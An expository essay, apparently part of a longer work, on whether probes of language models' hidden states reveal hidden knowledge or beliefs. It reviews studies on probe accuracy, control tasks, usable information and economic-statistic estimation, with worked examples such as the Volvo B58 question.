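If a model had a single store of what it holds true, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. The evidence for this is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that CCS probes often did carry over, for instance from product reviews to unrelated tasks. Orgad and colleagues tested probes trained with labels on ten datasets and found that they rarely did better on a new dataset than a score built from the output logits. The exceptions were mostly datasets that call for similar skills, such as recalling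 facts. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on more realistic statements and confirmed earlier findings only in part. Statements written by the models themselves proved difficult. A defender of the view can reply that models keep different kinds of knowledge in different forms. The claim is then about one kind of knowledge at a time, and the most careful study of it, by Gekhman and colleagues, concerns facts about named people, products and books.

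### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. They start with a question, a list of plausible answers, and any method of scoring answers that uses the model. They then pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, averaged over different wordings of the question. If the correct answer scores higher in every pair, the model knows the fact perfectly by that scoring method.

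*K* resembles AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question. A probe can get a good AUC across a whole dataset by detecting which questions the model usually answers correctly and scoring every answer to them highly, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score, which can use the hidden states, gives a higher average *K* than every external score, which can use only token probabilities. The difference must be larger than chance would explain. The researchers tried three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True). Their internal score was a linear probe.

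The researchers asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) about 1,700 questions of four types: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these types because each question has only one answer, and it is hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times with some randomness, and another language model judged which answers were correct. For 64% of questions, the official answer was not among the 1,000, so the researchers added it.

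They trained each probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answered correctly when it took the most probable token at each step. They used that answer as the correct example and got an incorrect one by making the model's sampling more random until it produced a mistake. They took both examples from the same question because a model's right answers mostly come from questions it knows and its wrong answers from questions it doesn't, so a probe trained on an ordinary mixture could learn to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers.

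The probe had the highest average *K* for all three models and all four types of question. Its relative advantage over the best external score, which was always P(True), averaged 40%, equivalent to a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because the model was much better at checking answers by P(True) than at producing them.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the official answer above every wrong one. The figure falls to 7.2% of all questions under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the official answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain much of this on the marriage questions, which had an average of more than 200 different candidates each, based on the numbers given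 for the judge's work.

The practical benefit was small. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, averaged over the three models. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. Choosing a right answer whenever the 1,000 included one would have given 44.3%, so the probe succeeded in only a little over half of those cases. When the official answer was added to the sets that lacked it, the probe reached 32.0%. The extra eight points are not available in practice, because the model did not produce those answers itself.

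### The Volvo B58

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's 1,000 answers included "Volvo", which the judge accepted, but not "Volvo Buses". The four methods scored the candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Corrected for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
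| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. P(True) does better, ranking "Volvo Buses" above three incorrect answers and "Volvo" above two, but it doesn't distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so by its scores Gemma knows the fact perfectly.

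All six of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so with the usual cutoff of 0.5 it would classify every candidate as incorrect, including the two correct ones. "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". With six candidates, a random order would also put the two correct answers on top one time in fifteen. The example illustrates the definition well, but the evidence for hidden knowledge has to come from the full set of questions.

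### The argument from unseen facts

The main argument for the view rules out other sources for the probe's information, and it doesn't depend on the size of any gap. Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the probe's training data, and for marriages they also made sure that no person asked about in training was the answer to a test question. The probe can't have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from its labels, and it never receives the words of the question. If it reliably ranks the right manufacturer first, the model's hidden state must contain something that distinguishes that manufacturer from the wrong ones. The text given to the model doesn't say which candidate is right, so the information must come from the model's parameters, which were set in training.

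This argument rules out the idea that the probe supplies the facts. Halving the training set to 1,000 questions also made very little difference to the probe's performance. If the labels were teaching the probe facts, we would expect it to do noticeably better with more of them. The probe seems to learn something simple and general about how correct answers differ from incorrect ones.

It's less clear that this information is the model's knowledge of each fact. A hidden state can contain information that makes an answer more plausible without containing the answer. Suppose a model has never learned who a certain Norwegian novelist married, but represents the novelist as Norwegian and born around 1900. A probe that learned to favour candidates of matching nationality and period would often put the right person near the top. All the information would still come from the model, but the model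 wouldn't know whom the novelist married. This worry is greater for quantities such as a county's unemployment rate, which a probe could estimate from related information, than for arbitrary facts like marriages. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the worry by choosing questions that are hard to guess and by taking the wrong answers from the model itself, since these tend to be plausible too.

The probe might also have learned a cue from its training pairs that is unrelated to particular facts. The correct examples were the model's most natural answers and the incorrect ones came from very random sampling, so the probe could have learned to favour whatever the model was likely to write. That preference can't explain the 9% of questions where the best-scoring answer was one the model never wrote. But the correct examples also had to match the official answer exactly, whereas the random ones could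 take any form. A probe that had learned to favour names in their official form would tend to score "Volvo Buses" above "Volvo", and official answers above others generally. The researchers don't report a test that rules this out.

### Competence and performance

Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to a distinction that Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s. A speaker's competence is their knowledge of a language, and their performance is what they say, which also depends on memory, attention and slips of the tongue. Someone who makes a grammatical mistake when tired still knows the grammar. Psychologists similarly distinguish understanding a word from being able to produce it, and people sometimes can't recall a name they know. If we accept that people know things they can't produce on demand, a model could also know a fact that it fails to produce in a thousand attempts.

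Behavioural tests alone provide good evidence of such failures in much stronger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a model as encoding a fact if it could usually supply the fact when given the passage leading up to it. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it could usually answer all four questions about it, two asked in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

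GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, couldn't recall 25% to 33%. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. The pattern of failures is stronger evidence of unexpressed knowledge. Models were worse at answering the reversed questions than the direct ones, but no worse at recognising the right answer in a multiple-choice version. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly.

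These results make it much more credible that models have knowledge they don't express. They also suggest that reaching it may not require a probe. Calderon and colleagues propose that the right prompt or context may bring out knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals.

The comparison with people also has a weak point. When a name is on the tip of my tongue and someone suggests it, I recognise it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is P(True), which measures the model's response when someone proposes an answer. Gekhman and colleagues measure the probe's advantage over P(True), so their gap consists of cases where the model didn't properly recognise the right answer even when shown it. Gemma assigned "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct. A person who responded like that would not have the name on the tip of their tongue, and we would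 probably say they weren't sure.

A defender could reply that answering a P(True) prompt is also performance, since the model has to understand the instruction and turn its judgment into a letter. That is reasonable for small models, which often handle such instructions badly. On a test of gender stereotypes, Orgad and colleagues found that P(True) ranked a Mistral model's answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.45, while their probe reached 0.92. But if every response counts as performance, no behaviour could show that the model lacks the competence. Linguists attribute competence to speakers because it explains most of their correct speech. Similarly, the information a probe reads would count as competence only if it helped explain the model's correct answers.

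### Labels for the probe and none for the output scores

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions of exactly the same types as those in the test. The output scores involved no such training. This difference may explain why the probe was more accurate.

The simplest form of this objection, that labels show where to place a threshold, can't explain a higher *K*, because *K*, like AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. A badly placed threshold may still explain much of the surplus in studies that compare accuracies, as it did for Burns and colleagues.

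Labels could help the output scores in other ways, though. The researchers could have fitted a weighted combination of the three scores, or put solved examples into the prompt for P(True). Neither would have revealed anything about the test questions, so both would have been as fair as training the probe. If the probe's advantage disappeared, we would have to conclude that the outputs already contained the knowledge. We can't tell from the published comparison whether it would disappear.

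A related difficulty is that Gekhman and colleagues tried only three output scores. By definition, hidden knowledge requires an internal score that beats every output score, and an untried one might do better than the best of these three. They say that a better probe might likewise extract more from the hidden states, and argue that one successful probe is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists. But while a better probe would strengthen their claim, a better output score could refute it.

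Taken literally, the definition may even be impossible to satisfy at the last layer. A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its final hidden state has numbers, so someone with all the token probabilities could usually recover that hidden state and apply the probe to it. The resulting score would technically be external, and it would match the probe's exactly. The argument doesn't extend directly to earlier layers, which the researchers also searched for the best probe. Still, it suggests that hidden knowledge is best understood as knowledge that the obvious ways of using a model's outputs fail to reveal. This claim is more modest, but it is useful because people do use models in those ways.

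### Whether ranking an answer first is knowing it

We don't usually say that someone knows a fact just because they would rank it above the alternatives. A contestant who has no idea who wrote a novel may still find one of four names more likely than the others. Gekhman and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their lists are long and include the wrong answers the model gives most often. Ranking the correct answer above all of those is much harder than picking it from four names.

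Their definition also requires more than their experiment tested. It averages over all wordings of a question, but they used only one to save computation. They also note that they didn't check related facts. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should presumably also know that Paris is in France. Similarly, a model that really knew that Volvo made the B58 should be able to use this when asked whether the B58 is a Swedish product or where to order spare parts. A high rank for "Volvo Buses" on one question doesn't show whether the model can do this.

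The more serious gap for the question of belief is between having information about a fact and taking it to be true. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and when asked to check, it rated "BMW" as very probably correct. Everything it did suggests that it believed BMW made the B58, or at least leaned that way. The probe's ranking shows that Gemma's hidden states contained evidence for the right answer. A detective's files can likewise contain the evidence that identifies the culprit while the detective sincerely suspects someone else. It would be odd to say that the detective secretly believes the truth, and someone who identified the culprit from the files would not have found out what the detective believes.

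Defenders of the view can accept this for some cases and deny it for others. When a model gives the right answer a high P(True) but seldom writes it, as Llama often did, it is natural to say that the model knows the answer but fails to produce it. The detective's case better fits the part of the surplus that P(True) does not account for.

### What the models had read

One way to test this view is to check whether the facts in question were in the model's training data. If a probe's surplus is unexpressed knowledge, the surplus should be large for facts in the training data that the model has trouble recalling, and absent for facts the model could not have learned.

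In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They searched the data for names that occur exactly once and had another language model write four-option questions from the passages containing them. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered 53.6% of these questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Ye and colleagues contrast this with a probe score of 84%, but that figure is the average probability the probe gave to correct answers, and it leaves out the probabilities the probe gave to incorrect ones. A classifier modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's provides a better comparison. It scored all four options and chose the highest, and was right 75.7% of the time, a surplus of 22 points.

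For the most frequent names, the surplus was only four points (90.8% against 86.5%). It was also smaller in larger models, falling to 11 points on the rare names in a model with 32 billion parameters. Both results fit the idea that models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them, and that larger models retrieve them better.

Some of the 22-point gap comes from how the model was tested. Its figure is an average over eleven answers per question, ten of them sampled with some randomness, whereas the classifier made one fixed choice. Adding five solved examples about other topics to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on the rare names to 63.3%, which closes more than two-fifths of the gap without any access to hidden states.

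The results on facts that the model couldn't have read are harder to reconcile with this view. Ye and colleagues also wrote questions about events that took place after OLMo 2's release. On a set about current events, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 47.5% of the time and the classifier 67.1%. This surplus of almost 20 points is nearly as large as the one for rare facts in the training data. The model may have been able to answer some of these questions from older knowledge, so the researchers removed any question that at least one of three OLMo 2 models had answered correctly in eleven attempts without answer options. On the remaining current-events questions, the surplus was still 20 points (32.9% for the model and 52.9% for the classifier). On a second set, taken from news quizzes, the surplus was less than one point.

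A classifier that does well on events after the model's training can't be reading the model's memory of those events. It may be using what the model knows about the people and places involved to judge which option is most plausible, or it may have found a difference in how the question writers phrased correct and incorrect options. Either could also explain part of the surplus on the rare names. Subtracting one surplus from the other wouldn't show how much, because the two sets of questions differ in topic and source as well as in whether the model had read the answers.

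## The view that the probe does the extra work itself

Another explanation for the probe's extra accuracy is that it combines clues the model hasn't combined itself. A hidden state might contain many clues about a question but no judgment on it. The probe would learn from its training labels how the clues relate to the truth, and its output would be a judgment the model never made. This could explain how the classifier of Ye and colleagues did well on events that happened after the model's training.

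### What the uncle shows

The simplest case is Levinstein and Herrmann's example of the forecaster with the unreliable uncle. Suppose the uncle predicts whether each of 200 stocks will rise or fall. Half of them rise and half fall, and he is wrong about every one, so his accuracy is 0%. The forecaster reverses every tip and is right 100% of the time. The surplus is 100 points, the largest possible, even though every forecast is the opposite of what the uncle thinks.

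The uncle's tips would still be useful if he were sometimes right. If he were right on 30% of stocks, the reversed tips would be right on 70%, and only an uncle who was right half the time would be useless. Similarly, when Villuri and colleagues negated the question in their logic test, the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B fell to 38%, so anyone who reversed all its answers would have been right 62% of the time.

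The forecaster gets all information about particular stocks from the uncle and adds only the rule that the uncle is always wrong. The rule comes from comparing past tips with past prices, and the uncle doesn't know it. A probe's training labels serve the same purpose as the past prices. They show how the contents of the hidden states relate to the truth, which the model may never have learned.

A few dozen past tips would be more than enough to discover the rule. The uncle example shows that a probe trained on very few labels can still add a lot, because something very simple learned from those labels can account for all of the probe's advantage over the model's own answers.

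The analogy is misleading in one way, which is that the uncle has an opinion about every stock, and anyone who knew about the reversal could work it out, while a model may have no opinion about the question. A life insurer is a closer comparison. Insurers can often predict how long applicants will live better than the applicants can, using only their answers on a form and a table of past deaths. The applicants know their age and whether they smoke, but they don't know the insurer's estimate.

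### The information argument

A more general argument suggests that a probe could do all of the work. In information theory, the mutual information between two things measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If *T* is the label and *R* is the set of hidden states, it is

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states are known.

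Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence does. The model computes the states from the sentence, so they can't add information, and someone with unlimited computing power could work backwards from the states to the sentence, so no information is lost. The proof doesn't depend on the model having learned anything, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as the network gives every sentence different hidden states.

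An unlimited probe could therefore reconstruct the sentence "Tripoli is a city in Libya" from the hidden states and look up Tripoli in an atlas. Its accuracy would show nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and say that we could learn only about language from perfect probes.

Real probes have no built-in source of facts, such as an atlas, and must learn everything from their labels. The argument from unseen facts therefore rules out the extreme version of this view, in which the probe supplies the facts as well as the reasoning. Real probes also extract much less information than is theoretically possible. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either hidden states from the language model BERT or fastText vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for words that ignore the surrounding sentence. BERT's states can't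 in theory contain less information than the word vectors, but the probes did no better with BERT in six of the eleven languages. For Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, and recommend that researchers study how easy information is to extract instead of how much there is.

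### Control tasks

Researchers usually try to stop a probe from doing too much by keeping it simple, which is the main reason most probes are linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is simple enough. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. The hidden states can't encode made-up labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which label goes with which word.

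A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real labels, but also 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two figures selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned almost any labelling. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the real labels barely changed, but its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

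Hewitt and Liang also found signs that the larger probe was combining clues. It often mistook singular proper nouns that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. They suspect that the probe detected clues to a plural and clues to a proper noun separately, then combined them. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as other researchers had done.

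Pimentel and colleagues oppose penalising a probe for its ability to memorise, since knowing a language partly means memorising words. They argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the information in the hidden states. They are right if the aim is to measure information, but this is a poor rule for finding beliefs, because then it matters whether the model or the probe drew the conclusion.

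Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffle the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of about 0.28 AUC on states from a Llama model and 0.26 on those from a Qwen model, which shows that they detect more than position.

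### What a linear probe can still do

Keeping a probe linear prevents it from doing some kinds of work but not others. A hidden state might have one number for the country a city is really in (+1 for Libya, −1 for Italy) and another for the country named in the statement. The statement is true when the two numbers match. No weighted sum of the numbers can separate true statements from false ones, because the true pairs are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and the false pairs are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). But if the model multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so a linear probe can use it to separate them. If a linear probe succeeded here, it would show that the model had already compared the two countries.

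*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition that fits this example. It starts with a family of readers, such as all linear ones, that predict the label. Each reader's penalty is the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The usable information is how much the lowest penalty in the family falls when the readers can see the data. In the example, a linear reader gets no usable information from the two original numbers and one bit from their product.

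Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues compare this to intercepting an enemy's encrypted messages. The messages contain the enemy's plans in the sense of information theory, but nobody can use them until someone decrypts them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a representation that encodes a label very nonlinearly can have a lot of information about it but little that a linear reader can use.

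This helps to answer the information argument, because an untrained network may preserve the whole sentence without making its truth usable. But a linear probe can still add and subtract. For example, if the hidden state contained the sizes of both numbers in one of Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons, a probe would only need to subtract one from the other. Success at that task is therefore weaker evidence that the model worked out the answer itself than success at matching cities with countries would be.

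Villuri and colleagues define knowledge in terms of usable information. On their definition, a model knows whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear observer can predict its validity from a hidden state. This definition is convenient for measurement, but it doesn't distinguish a verdict the model has reached from one the observer could reach by adding up information in the hidden state. The distinction matters most for quantities that are roughly sums of others, such as many economic statistics.

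### Estimating county statistics

In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested whether language models contain more economic information than appears in their answers. The largest dataset covers nine statistics for 3,142 US counties in 2019. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the number it wrote next. They also saved the prompt's last-token hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, from the 25th of the model's 32 layers.

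Their probe is a ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a quantity instead of a yes or a no. If *y* is the true statistic for a county and *h* is the hidden state, it chooses the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

Σ(*y* − *w*·*h* − *b*)² + *α*Σ*w*²

The first sum penalises errors and the second penalises large weights. Without the second, the regression could fit its training data by accident, because it has thousands of weights and sometimes only a few dozen counties to learn from. Buckmann and colleagues tested the probe only on counties from states that they had left out of its training data.

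They scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order and around 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one. These are the results for six of the nine statistics.

| County statistic | Probe | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Personal income per head | 0.73 | 0.61 |
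| Population change since the previous year | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The written answers were slightly better for population and unemployment, which are widely published, but the probe was much better for rarer statistics. In a comparison across models, the probe's average advantage was about 16 points of rank correlation for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Training on 50 labelled examples was enough for the probe to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic across all five datasets, which cover US counties, US companies and regions in Europe.

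Rank correlation ignores scale, so answers that are all too high or all too low don't lower the model's score. Part of the problem is that, except for population, the model's answers clustered on a few values, and a model that gives hundreds of counties the same figure can't rank them. For population, it wrote the exact figure for many counties, especially large ones. The probe's estimates were spread more smoothly but didn't reproduce exact values. We would expect this pattern if the model sometimes wrote answers from memory while the probe always estimated.

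Buckmann and colleagues also compared counties within each state that had at least 50 of them. The probe still beat the written answers in most of these states for every statistic they could test except population, so its advantage doesn't come only from telling rich states from poor ones.

### An estimate the model never made

A regression could produce estimates like these from more general information. Suppose the hidden state encodes how wealthy and how urban a county is, each on a scale where 0 is average, and the percentage of mortgages in arrears is 2.0 − 0.6 × wealth + 0.3 × urbanness. A wealthy county with average urbanness (1 and 0) has a rate of 1.4%, a poor urban county (−1 and 1) has 2.9%, and a poor rural one (−1 and −1) has 2.3%. The model writes "2%" for all three. A regression trained on other counties learns the coefficients −0.6 and 0.3 from their labels and gets all three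 right.

In this example, the model supplies each county's wealth and urbanness, and the labels supply the formula. Nothing about the finished probe would reveal this. If the weights *a* read off wealth and the weights *c* read off urbanness, the probe's weights are −0.6*a* + 0.3*c*. This is a single list of 4,096 numbers, as it would be if the probe had found the model's own stored estimate of arrears.

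Suppose a researcher invents an index equal to three times a county's wealth minus twice its urbanness. A probe could predict the index almost perfectly after training on a few dozen counties, while the model couldn't give its value if asked. The probe would be far more accurate than the model's answers, even though the model can't have learned the values of an index that didn't exist when it was trained.

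A standard control task wouldn't expose the problem. If each county had a random value, no probe could predict the values for counties in other states, so the probe for the invented index would have excellent selectivity. But selectivity only measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. It can't distinguish a quantity the model has computed from a weighted sum of things it has computed, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. An invented index would be a better control, because it would show how large a surplus a probe can produce without a stored answer.

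In *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) explicitly combined language models' answers in a similar way. When asked for hourly numbers of taxi pick-ups in a part of New York, a language model responds that it doesn't have the data or produces random numbers. However, it can identify the Garment District as mainly commercial and Arden Heights as mainly residential, which is a good guide to when people travel. Li and colleagues asked language models to name features relevant to a statistic and to score each place on them from 0 to 10. They then trained ordinary statistical models to predict the statistic from the scores.

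With GPT-4o, this gave a smaller error than asking for the statistic directly on 37 of 41 tasks. The exceptions were two measures of air pollution, Covid-19 figures and home values, where the data may have been easy to find online. With Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues also trained models on hidden states, and the written scores did better than the hidden states on 18 of the 41 tasks. So a gain in accuracy over the model's direct answers, much like a probe's, can come from combining a few facts in the model's written output, and in this case we can see that the combining happens outside the model.

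On some tasks, much of the improvement over the model's direct answers comes from learning the typical value from the labels. For New York taxi pick-ups, GPT-4o's direct answers had an error of 3.11, and the method based on features had an error of 1.47. Predicting the average for every area would have given 1.65, so only the improvement from 1.65 to 1.47 came from the model's output about each area. Buckmann and colleagues avoid this problem by using rank correlation, since predicting the average everywhere doesn't rank anything.

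Researchers can also test what a probe contributes by training it on something simpler than hidden states. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other. Linear models trained on these vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 42% to 57% of the variation in the years when historical figures died. Earlier researchers had predicted the population and GDP of countries and cities in the same way. Probes on a language model's hidden states did considerably better, but probes on fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which are separate for people who share a name, matched those on Llama 2 7B for years of death. Nobody would attribute beliefs to a table of word vectors, so a probe that can estimate such facts from a model's hidden states isn't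 enough to show that the model has beliefs about them.

The same kind of comparison applies to probes that predict whether a model's answers are right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved these predictions by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the type of question, a difference within the noise. The paper's explanation is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model doesn't need to represent.

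### Where inference stops being the model's knowledge

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". In their example, the share of mortgages in arrears in Orange County may never have appeared in the training data, but the model's general understanding of US counties could inform an estimate. They also suggest that training models not to make things up may have made them less likely to guess.

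Whether such an estimate counts as the model's knowledge depends on where the inference takes place, in the model or in the probe. Someone who knows that a field is 20 metres by 30 knows, in a loose sense, that its area is 600 square metres, because they can multiply. Someone who knows a region's rainfall and soil doesn't thereby know its wheat yield, even if an agronomist could estimate it from those two facts, because they don't have the agronomist's rule for getting from the facts to the yield. A model is in the same position if its probe learned the rule from labels.

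Medical forecasts are a clear case. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) describes a probe that uses the same hidden states that lead to the model's own prediction, but weights them to fit the recorded outcomes of several thousand cancer patients. If a probe like this is more accurate than the model, it has made a better prognosis, and it would be strange to say that the model already knew which patients would die.

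The county statistics are harder to classify. To help show why, Buckmann and colleagues' second prompt contained only the name of the place and the year, as in "Orange County, California in 2019". It doesn't mention mortgages or any other statistic, so the model's hidden state can't be an answer to the question, and a probe trained on these states can only use general information about the place. For US companies, such a probe did about as well on most statistics as one trained on the full prompt, which suggests that the model contributed little beyond general information about each company. For counties and the other regions, the full prompt was better. Mentioning the statistic evidently made the model compute something relevant to it, so this part of the probe's extra accuracy is more plausibly the model's own work.

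If the model stored its estimates in a standard format, a probe trained on some statistics should be able to read others. When Buckmann and colleagues tested this, the probe usually did worse than the model's written answers. A probe trained on unemployment in Britain and the rest of Europe also did poorly on US counties. Each statistic seems to need its own weights, as we would expect if the probe were learning a different formula from the labels each time.

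However, Buckmann and colleagues also improved on the model's written answers without using any true values for the statistic they wanted to estimate. They trained a small neural network on the true values of the other statistics and the model's written answers for that one. Its estimates were better than the written answers by an average of 7.2 points. Psychologists have likewise found that a formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert, because it keeps the general pattern and leaves out the inconsistencies. If a model tends to write higher arrears for poorer counties, but does so erratically, the network can learn that tendency and apply it consistently. The network's rule would then come at least partly from the model, so these estimates are closer to the model's opinion than those of a probe trained on true arrears.

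A model can also try to make the inference itself. Buckmann and colleagues gave the same questions to QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Asked about mortgage arrears in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it tried to recall the national rate, noted that the county had some economic problems, and guessed that its rate was a little above the state average. A regression might make this kind of estimate from a hidden state, but here the model made it itself, in reasoning we can read. The reasoning used a median of 1,767 tokens, against 8 for the ordinary model it was built from. It helped substantially with the three county statistics on which the ordinary model did worst, but did not consistently improve accuracy overall, and a probe on the ordinary model's hidden states still beat both models on most statistics. If QwQ had known the right formulas and only needed to apply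 them, reasoning should have brought it closer to the probe's accuracy. It seems to have known roughly whether each clue suggested a higher or lower figure, while the probe had learned from the labels how much weight to give each clue.

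## The view that the probe detects truth and not belief

Even if a language model did all the computing behind a probe's verdicts, the probe might not be reading the model's beliefs. Probes usually learn from truth labels, so training favours whatever in the hidden states best predicts those labels. The model's beliefs may predict them fairly well, but if something else predicts them better, training will favour that instead.

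How much computation a probe does is a separate issue from whether it detects belief or truth. A probe might combine several clues into a good prediction of what the model believes, and so detect belief despite doing much of the computation itself. Another might detect truth with almost no computation of its own, by reading off a single number that the model computes and that matches the truth more often than the model's beliefs do.

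### What training penalises

Researchers often train probes by minimising a penalty called binary cross-entropy, as in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). For each statement, the penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 when *q* is 0.9 and 2.303 when *q* is 0.1.

Suppose the training set has ten statements and the model has false beliefs about two of them. A faithful belief reader gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the model believes. Its penalty is 0.105 on eight statements and 2.303 on the other two, so its average penalty is (8 × 0.105 + 2 × 2.303)/10, or 0.545. A truth detector that gives 0.9 to the correct label has an average penalty of 0.105. The size of the gap depends on how confident the two probes are.

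| Probability given to the probe's own verdict | Belief reader's average penalty | Truth detector's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.010 |

The belief reader's penalty is lowest when it outputs 0.8, the share of the model's beliefs that are true. If the model is almost certain of everything it believes, a faithful reader should output 0.99, but it would then have a higher penalty than a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement.

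The bias also appears in how training changes the probe's weights. Each statement changes them in proportion to the gap between the probe's output and the label. For the belief reader at 0.9, this gap is 0.9 on each false belief and 0.1 on each true one. If the hidden states are of similar size, the two false beliefs together contribute 1.8 and the eight true ones 0.8. Training therefore mostly pushes the probe to stop reporting the model's mistakes.

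This pressure only has a lasting effect if the probe has something else to use. A hidden state contains what the model computed from the text, and a probe can be right where the model's belief is wrong only if some of that still indicates the truth. It might be evidence that the model didn't act on, as with Gemma and the Volvo B58. It might also just be the style of the sentence. A model that has learned popular misconceptions could still represent some sentences as sounding like folk wisdom and others as sounding like a textbook, and a probe could learn to classify the folk wisdom as false.

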